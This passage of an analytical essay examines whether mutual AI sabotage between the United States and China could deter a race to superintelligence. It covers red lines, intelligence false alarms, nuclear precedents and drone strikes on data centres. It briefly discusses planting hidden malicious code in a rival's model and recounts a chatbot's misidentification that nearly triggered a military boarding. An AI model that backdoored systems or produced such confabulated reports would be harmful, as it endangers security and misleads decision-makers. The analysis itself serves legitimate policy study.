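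Cyberattacks on command systems face other obstacles. Nuclear forces already keep much of their equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. Even a successful attack would probably disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Delaney considers the more speculative idea of using tiny drones to block missile launchers, but expects that dozens of warheads would remain usable.

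Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. An opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon uses North Korea to show why economic growth alone would not be decisive. The country has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. He compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength counted most, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer state can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

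Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar case about conventional war. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended in disaster if the French and British had seen through it sooner. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and simple nets against drones. Military victory does not guarantee political control, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan. Weisiger expects AI propaganda to face the same problem, because people who suspect foreign manipulation may resist harder.

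### Where the case for survival is weaker

Most of these countermeasures take time. If the leader needed three years to build a system for tracking submarines and its rival needed two to build good decoys, the rival would keep its deterrent, but if the leader needed only one year, the rival would be vulnerable for a year. Fearon points out that the leader would also have to turn ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. A very fast intelligence explosion might shorten these steps, but a rival that anticipated this could disperse its existing weapons before it had new ones.

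A superintelligence might also find a method that nobody has imagined. Fearon replies that if analysts may assume any power that physics allows, no policy discussion is possible. Under that assumption, the only rational response would be to destroy all AI research, and racing would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to look for limits on what an AI could do. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out.

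Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat deterrence as certain to survive, but it provides no estimate of the chance that deterrence will fail, which a government would need when deciding whether to risk nuclear war.

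A nuclear deterrent also does not protect everything a state values. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize or defend territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues call a broader version of this advantage "subnuclear dominance". Few governments would risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining it, but some might think a covert cyberattack worthwhile.

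Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state win, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it win with almost no harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage might still leave its rivals alone, because a confrontation could interrupt its economic growth, reduce its trade, or put a few of its cities at risk. Rivals would have to guess both which kind of advantage was coming and whether the leading state would use it.

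### How fast the leaders are moving

Shulman and Armstrong's scenario depends on a lead of months growing into a gap of several weapons generations. Evidence from late 2026 bears on the speed of AI progress and the size of current leads, but only indirectly on military power.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main calculation gives a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, using Anthropic's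 version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative judgement that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. These findings are serious evidence for the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

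It is weak evidence about a lead between states, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. The table below shows why the rival's speed matters as much as the leader's. It assumes the leader starts three months ahead and measures every lead in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's speed compared with the old pace | Lead after a year if the rival keeps the old pace | Lead after a year if the rival speeds up equally |
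|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6.6 months | 3 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 27 months | 3 months |

If both sides move twice as fast as before, the rival can make up in six weeks what used to take three months. The leader therefore gains from acceleration only if it can keep its rival from speeding up too. The rival might do so by stealing the leader's models or building similar ones. Delaney notes that China might still fall behind even with the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them on.

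Google's statements about whether AI is accelerating its research are mixed. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, with humans still involved in the parts that AI was beginning to automate. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could contribute a great deal while other sources of progress slowed, or the situation may have changed between them. If Anthropic is accelerating and Google is not, leads between companies could widen. But both companies are American,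 so the comparison does not show whether the United States is pulling away from China.

### How large the leads are

A well-funded company can evidently catch up with a single release, at least on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Google's new model scored 53 on the organisation's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30.

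The gap between American and Chinese models also looks small by this measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's scores to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best publicly available closed models. He estimated that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind.

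The estimate shows that American companies have not kept a Chinese company from building models nearly as good as those the American companies sell. It does not measure the lead between the two countries, because it leaves out models that companies have not released, including some that METR's work at Anthropic covered. Chinese developers may also have better models than they publish. Benchmark scores do not show which country has more computing power, or which would be quicker to turn AI into weapons.

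Even a true lead of three months would mean little for military power unless AI enormously sped up the development of weapons. If a generation of weapons normally takes ten years, development would have to become forty times faster for three months to equal one generation. METR's factor of two applies to AI models' scores on well-specified tasks, which can rise without new weapons being built.

### Why a mistaken belief is enough

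A government decides whether to attack by comparing the futures it expects, so it can start a preventive war over a shift in power that would never have happened. In 2003, for example, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In the earlier calculation about Delaney and his readers, a state would fight if it believed the chance of a decisive advantage was above about 27 percent. A state that believed the chance was 30 percent would fight even if the true chance were zero.

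Mueller considers leaders' expectations about AGI more important to deterrence than the actual rate of progress. Weisiger likewise thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about it. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, his argument can prevent wars only among leaders who accept it. Conversely, a government that dismissed a real shift in power would have no motive to attack until it was too late.

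Technical evidence can become more alarming as it spreads. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks and that the estimates varied widely. People with access to the private data can also interpret it differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

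Analysts disagree about whether faster progress would make such mistakes less likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. A faster, more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security. A faster race could give states clearer information about a shift in power but also make the shift larger, because it would leave less time for the countermeasures that Fearon relies on.

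### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statements from September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Neither man says in these remarks that AI could disarm a nuclear power, and "winning" might refer mainly to markets and prestige. But a Chinese official who already feared American dominance could take such language as a statement of intent. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that American officials should tone down sweeping claims about AI "wonder weapons" because such claims could intensify nuclear competition.

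Official Chinese statements have put more weight on control. After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Such public statements reveal little about what either government expects from superintelligence, and a state that was secretly racing would have good reason to sound cautious.

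Other evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' conclusion that China is not racing to superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Moonshot's decision to publish its best model is also evidence, because a country seeking sole control of a decisive technology would have reason to keep its best systems secret. But a company's commercial choice is weak evidence about government policy, and China could start racing if it came to share American expectations.

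Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would fear losing nearly all its power to an American superintelligence, but he is describing a possible future, not what Chinese leaders think today. He expects their awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable and its effects more visible, although he thinks the Chinese establishment may still find talk of a decisive advantage too futuristic. China's current lack of alarm may therefore end once its leaders believe superintelligence is close.

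## Could a rival see the project and know when to act?

A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would have to decide when to act. Under MAIM, it needs a red line, a threshold beyond which it would sabotage the rival's AI project. The government must be able to tell when the rival has crossed the line. Otherwise, it may let a dangerous project finish or attack a harmless one. The rival must also know where the line is, or it may cross it by accident or decide that holding back would not prevent an attack.

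David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined both requirements in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He illustrates deterrence with American efforts to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the implicit red line is a large-scale attack, which both sides would recognise at once. He doubts that MAIM has a red line this clear.

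### Seven conditions for deterrence

Drawing on earlier work by Michael Mazarr and others, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and applies them to MAIM:

| Condition | How well MAIM meets it, according to Abecassis |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Poorly, because the proposed line comes so late that rivals might not respond in time |
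| Rivals can monitor the line | Poorly, because AI progress is hard to judge even for the developers |
| Rivals can communicate the line clearly | Poorly, because research becomes automated by degrees |
| Rivals are believably able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| Rivals are believably willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, which could escalate |
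| The threatened harm outweighs the possible gain | Doubtful, because a delay is a small penalty compared with world dominance |
| The threatened state responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

Abecassis considers the lack of a usable red line the main problem. Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion run by thousands of AI systems. Abecassis objects that a state could use such systems to work on ordinary software until shortly before a recursion. It might then need little time to produce something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

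Rivals could instead draw the line at developing systems capable of a recursion. But developers can approach that line without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A model that seemed short of the line when inspectors tested it might therefore cross it months later.

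A state can also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic called salami slicing. Anthropic's reports on its own research show how hard it could be to tell when such steps add up to crossing a red line. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company publicly stated in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In a confidential version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If a foreign government had set its red line at a doubling of research speed, Anthropic itself could not have been sure whether it had crossed that line.

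Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a line would also hold back useful AI that threatens nobody, so it would be closer to the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher prefer than to MAIM.

### What a foreign government can see

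Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM relies too heavily on observing computing power, chips and data centres. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it looks much the same from the outside whether it serves chatbot users or runs thousands of AI systems doing research. If better algorithms made a laboratory's training four times as efficient, one data centre could do the work that used to take four, and satellite images would show no change.

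Arnold's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than the developers of leading American models, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many American developers. They learned about R1 because DeepSeek announced it, but a state secretly pursuing superintelligence would not announce its progress.

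Arnold also notes that intelligence agencies would have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because American companies' security is lax, while Chinese laboratories have close ties to a state that can heavily monitor its citizens. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which partly offsets the American disadvantage. Either government might also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced and so avoid sabotage.

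Even extensive access to a project may not reveal how close it is to a recursion. METR's team at Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny describes as equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. Its estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. A foreign spy would probably see less and could not ask Anthropic's staff to explain it.

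The redactions also point to a problem for international inspections. Anthropic said it withheld much of the key evidence because publishing it could help other developers move faster. If so, the facts that would best show whether a recursion had begun might also help a rival start one. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and an inspector that both governments trusted might do the same. But a government deciding whether to attack would then have to accept the inspector's judgement without seeing most of the evidence.

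### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

With poor information, a government can miss a rival's bid for superintelligence or mistake an ordinary project for one. In one of Arnold's examples, American agencies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first. American agencies might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, and sabotage a project that poses no threat. China might then retaliate.

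A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer bids but attack more ordinary projects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that over many years an intelligence agency assesses 1,020 foreign AI projects, of which 20 are real bids and 1,000 are ordinary. The agency can require weak, moderate or strong evidence before it raises an alarm.

| Evidence required | Real bids detected | Ordinary projects flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Bids missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
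|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 10% | 18 | 100 | 2 | 15% |
| Moderate | 70% | 2% | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% |
| Strong | 50% | 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 67% |

In the first row, the agency judges 90 percent of projects correctly, yet false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than five to one because ordinary projects are much more common than bids. If it required strong evidence, most of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss half the bids.

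A government might attack even when it knew that most alarms were false. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's games, a risk of domination above 10 percent justified a preventive war. If every real bid would lead to domination, an alarm with a 15 percent chance of being correct would therefore justify war, and covert sabotage would require even less certainty.

Frequent false alarms would also weaken deterrence, since a state gains less by holding back if its rivals may attack it anyway. Suppose rivals stop 90 percent of bids, and each attack does the victim 1 unit of harm, whether or not it was making a bid. If rivals never attack ordinary projects, the threat deters any bid whose success is worth less than 9 units. If they mistakenly attack half of all ordinary projects, it deters only bids worth less than 4 units.

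Arnold describes a further danger. A state may expect its rival to attack because the rival thinks the state is close to superintelligence. The state may then strike first, especially if it suspects that the rival is close too. This could happen even if neither state were making a bid.

A second source of information can greatly reduce false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first source's. If each source were as accurate as in the first row of the table, and the agency acted only when both flagged a project, it would detect about 16 of the 20 bids and wrongly flag only about 10 of the 1,000 ordinary projects.

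In 2026, the American military almost acted on a false intelligence report that nobody had properly checked. The report, from that spring during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look trustworthy. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Aircraft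 were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying evidence and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. A single episode also can't show how often such mistakes happen. But it shows that a false alarm can get as far as a military operation, and that using two kinds of source is little protection if one chatbot interprets both. The Americans could at least have inspected the ship's cargo after boarding. It would be much harder to check a claim that a foreign data centre had begun to automate AI research, even after an attack.

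### Espionage, vague red lines and gradual responses

In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to make rivals' projects easier to see. They argue that intelligence agencies are already inclined to spy on foreign AI projects, and that security at most laboratories is too lax to keep out a capable state.

This is a good answer to the objection that rivals would see only buildings and chips. It is less convincing for American spies in China, if Arnold is right that Chinese laboratories are hard to get into. He also notes that the same access could let a spy steal a rival's methods. A company that discovered a spy would have good reason to tighten its security, whatever the spy's purpose, and both governments might then see less. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even a spy who obtained evidence might not know what it meant.

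Hendrycks and Khoja answer the worry about speed by citing projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. That would give rivals time to check their information and respond, although some of that time would pass before they noticed the recursion. The projections are also uncertain, because nobody has yet observed a recursion. If a red line at recursion would be too late, they would use inspections to enforce earlier ones.

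Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise, though they accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws likewise use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

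A vague line can even discourage salami slicing, because a state that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, so the only uncertainty is how much damage would bring a nuclear response, whereas a recursion could begin without any outsider noticing. The comparison with law has a similar weakness, because a court can hear evidence from both sides after the event, while a government considering sabotage must decide beforehand with whatever its spies have found. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore show that a red line can work without exact wording, but not that it can work when rivals cannot see whether someone has crossed it.

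The proposal for gradual responses deals better with false alarms. If states begin with limited sabotage, acting on a mistake does less damage than a mistaken missile strike would, and the victim has a chance to explain itself before the next step. But responding in stages also gives a real bid more time to succeed. Gradual responses are therefore most useful if a recursion takes years, and could be too slow if it takes weeks.

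Better inspections would reduce both missed bids and false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because rivals need inspections to see whether a state has crossed the red line. Until they can see that, their threat may be too weak to persuade states to accept inspections. Rivals could instead threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary AI projects or things unrelated to AI, but he calls this a form of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

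It may be possible to break the circle gradually. Spies might learn enough to make a rough threat believable, that threat could persuade a rival to accept limited inspections, and the inspections could then allow a more precise threat. Hendrycks and Khoja have a process like this in mind. It works only if the early threats persuade the rival to negotiate without causing the conflict they are supposed to prevent.

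In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Some people compared the channel to a Cold War hotline, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other.

The White House said that both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement on the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, because both terms cover AI in general. A red line would need more careful wording, because an American warning against building "super intelligence" could now refer to any chatbot.

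The channel could still help correct a false alarm. If the United States had asked about the Chinese ship, for example, China could have said what was on board and offered an inspection in port. A government accused of secretly trying to build superintelligence could use the channel to deny it, but a guilty government would deny it too. To be believed, an innocent government might have to let inspectors into its data centres, and the two countries have announced no arrangement for that.

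## Would an attack work, and would it stay limited?

Even a government that knew a rival was close to superintelligence might have no good way to stop the rival. Sabotage would have to slow the rival's project enough to matter, without starting a war that did more harm than the delay was worth. Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about both points. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes and, since March 2026, drone strikes on commercial data centres.

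### What an attack would have to achieve

To end a project permanently, an attacker would have to remove everything its owner could use to restart it, and much of that is easy to back up. A trained model is a long list of numbers. A trillion numbers at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so the owner can keep copies in many places. Developers also save copies during training, so an attack mid-run destroys only the work since the last save. Delaney lists assassinating leading researchers among the steps China might take, but the project would still have their code and notes.

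Chips, buildings and power supplies are much harder to replace, so attacking them could more realistically cause a delay. The largest training runs use enormous numbers of advanced chips at a few very large sites, and a handful of factories make those chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

An attacker who only wants to deter a project may never have to damage anything, but the threatened delay must be long enough to change the owner's plans. An owner who expects to lose six months to sabotage might start six months earlier.

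Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025) that states could not count on sabotage even to delay a rival. The owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to another one. Developers might also learn to train models across many smaller sites, or put the most important sites underground. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this uncertainty with nuclear retaliation, which is almost certain to cause devastation once a state orders it. A state that doubts its sabotage will work cannot threaten it convincingly, and a rival that knows this has less reason to stop.

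One reader commented under the essay that these problems lie mostly in the future. The reader argued that states can cripple any current project on the scale needed for superintelligence, because such projects depend on a few huge, poorly secured sites. The reader accepted that unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, and wanted states to agree to keep their computing power concentrated and exposed to attack.

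Delaney later suggested a form of sabotage that keeping copies of the model would not protect against. If China planted hidden malicious code in an American model, every copy would contain it. China might get some of the same benefit by falsely claiming to have planted the code, because American commanders might then not trust the model with military work. The owner could still train a clean model, but would need to show that it was clean.

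### How long the loss of chips would matter

How long an attack on data centres would delay a country depends on how fast new chips arrive. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys part of it. Suppose also that new chips keep arriving on schedule and the country has somewhere to install them. The last column adds an attack that stops chip production for a year, after which production resumes where it left off.

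| Chips the project needs, compared with the stock before the attack | Delay if half the stock is lost | Delay if 90% is lost | Delay if 90% is lost and production stops for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 7 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| Twice as many | 4 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Eight times as many | 1 month | 2 months | 14 months |

A country that is doubling its stock of chips every year would soon make up most of the loss if an attack destroyed 90 percent of them. Stopping production does more lasting harm because it delays every later delivery. The figures leave out damaged power supplies and frightened investors, which would lengthen the delay, and better algorithms, which would shorten it.

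The owner could also give the project a larger share of whatever survived. If the leading project used a tenth of the country's AI chips and an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the country's total, the government could in principle give the project the remaining tenth and keep it running at full speed. In practice the project would slow down somewhat, because chips scattered over many sites work together less efficiently. But to be sure of stopping the project, an attacker might still have to destroy nearly all the country's large data centres, including those that serve ordinary customers.

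Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a temporary measure, so for them even a short delay could be enough if the attacker could repeat the attack. A yearly attack that set a project back six months each time would roughly halve the project's speed.

But repeated attacks can cause only limited delay if victims learn to block each method, as Barnett and Scher fear. Suppose the first attack causes a six-month delay and each later one causes 70 percent as much delay as the one before. The total delay can never exceed 20 months, however many attacks follow. If each attack causes only half as much delay as the last, the limit is 12 months. Repeated sabotage could therefore delay the victim by years only if the attacker found new methods about as fast as the victim blocked old ones.

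### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and the results give some idea of how victims respond.

| Attack | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 7 June 1981 | Wrecked the reactor before it began operating | Disputed, but Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991 |
| Israeli air strike on a Syrian reactor, 6 September 2007 | Wrecked the reactor before it began operating | Syria never rebuilt it |
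| Stuxnet, which researchers found in 2010 | Probably broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran | 18 months to two years according to American officials, less according to some outside experts |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists | A few months according to an early American intelligence assessment, up to two years according to the Pentagon |

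The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, once seen as a clear success, had set off a secret nuclear weapons programme that did not exist before. France had built the reactor, and foreign technicians and inspectors would have made it hard to use secretly for weapons. After the attack, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. This was slower and more difficult, but Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years later. Iraq lost the programme only after its defeat in the Gulf War, when inspectors found and dismantled its sites.

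Iran also responded to sabotage by expanding its nuclear program. It replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. After an explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage but made the programme harder to monitor. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the uranium was. By 1 March 2026, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

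Syria is the best evidence that a single attack can work. Its reactor depended on North Korean help, and its government did not try to build another before civil war began in 2011. A state with its own experts and money is more likely to recover, and the United States and China have more AI experts and money than any other country.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In some respects an AI project is harder to stop than a nuclear programme. Anyone with access to an AI model can copy it, which nobody can do with enriched uranium. An inspector who deleted a model therefore could not be sure that no copy remained, whereas nuclear inspectors could tell when they had dismantled Iraq's programme. Companies also buy AI chips by the hundred thousand for ordinary business, while governments restrict the trade in centrifuges.

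Delay could matter more in an AI race, however. Iran's attackers already had far stronger armed forces, so a delay only postponed the day Iran might get a bomb. In an AI race, a delay can change which state builds superintelligence first. Suppose the leader is 24 months from superintelligence and its rival is 30 months away. If the rival's sabotage delays the leader by a year, the rival will finish six months ahead.

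Stealing a model can work as a kind of sabotage. A reader who replied to Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that theft narrows the gap between the two states, and the gap is what makes superintelligence threatening. Theft also destroys nothing, so the victim has less reason to treat it as an act of war.

The comparison is weakest on retaliation, because Iraq, Syria and Iran could not answer with nuclear weapons.

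### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran damaged American-owned data centres while retaliating for American and Israeli strikes. 404 Media reported that the disruption began on 1 March, when what Amazon called "objects" hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. About 60 of Amazon's cloud services failed in the region.

The next day, Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the Emirates and that another drone had landed near one of its facilities in Bahrain. Its statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged". Reuters described the strike in the Emirates as the first known military action to disrupt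 a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

Later in March, drones disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again, though this time Amazon did not confirm any direct damage to its buildings (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*). On 24 March, Amazon's public status page still listed services in Bahrain as "disrupted" (w.media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026). That entry dated from 3 March, so it is poor evidence of how much was still out of order. Service clearly failed for more than a day, but it is less clear how long full recovery took.

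These strikes show that a few drones can put large commercial data centres out of action. Amazon limited the harm by urging customers to move their work to other regions, and its business elsewhere carried on. A developer with spare chips on another continent could move a training run in the same way, unless the run needed every chip at a single huge site.

Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf are a poor guide to whether a government would start a war by attacking data centres. Iran was already under attack, and it hit buildings in two smaller countries without nuclear weapons. A decision by China or the United States to attack the other's home territory would be very different. But the war suggests that once fighting starts, data centres may become targets even if the war has nothing to do with AI, and that countries hosting another state's computers are also at risk.

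### Attacks between nuclear powers

The more a government expects an attack to achieve, the more risk of escalation it might accept. Suppose its leaders consider nuclear war twice as bad as domination by a rival. If sabotage would lower the chance of domination by 40 percentage points, they might accept up to 20 points of added risk of nuclear war. If it would cause only a short delay and lower the chance of domination by 10 points, they should accept no more than 5. Doubts about whether an attack would work therefore also reduce how much risk of escalation leaders should accept.

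In their March 2025 commentary, Rehman and colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could carry out the attacks that MAIM might require. In Mazarr's restatement of the argument, each would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, which neither could do without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also use it to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, and Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

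The figure of hundreds of targets applies to an attempt to cripple a whole country's AI industry. Disrupting one training run might take only a single successful cyberattack, but the owner could recover fairly soon. The easy attacks that are least likely to start a war are therefore also unlikely to achieve much. This makes the number of targets a stronger objection to using MAIM to hold back a determined state for years than to using it for a warning or a brief interruption.

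A missile attack could be mistaken for a nuclear one. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have a missile that could both reach the mainland United States and be recognised as non-nuclear. If China launched a missile at a data centre there, American officials would have only minutes to decide whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

Cyberattacks could also lead to nuclear threats. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If such warnings have deterred attacks on the American power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, they might also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

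Governments could make milder threats that are easier to believe. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026, calls the lack of a clear American policy on such attacks a significant gap. It recommends committing to respond to the theft of models or attacks on AI facilities with measures such as economic sanctions. Officials would keep a detailed plan secret and publish a less specific version. A state that feared losing its independence might attack anyway and accept the sanctions, so this policy would work better against theft and minor sabotage than against a desperate rival.

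### Retaliation in kind

A victim could instead sabotage the attacker's AI. In the earlier example, the attack delayed the leader's finish from 24 to 36 months, while its rival was due to finish in 30. If the leader replied with sabotage that also delayed the rival by a year, the rival would need 42 months, and the leader would again be six months ahead. The exchange would not help a rival that attacked in order to win, but it would give both states an extra year to make AI safe or reach an agreement. It could also help a third country that nobody had attacked.

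Past attacks have sometimes led to limited retaliation. After Stuxnet, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to Iran disrupted the websites of dozens of American financial institutions. In June 2025, Iran responded to the American air strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day. In 2026, the fighting spread to several Gulf states. The same dispute led to both limited and wide retaliation, so one restrained response is weak evidence that the next will be restrained.

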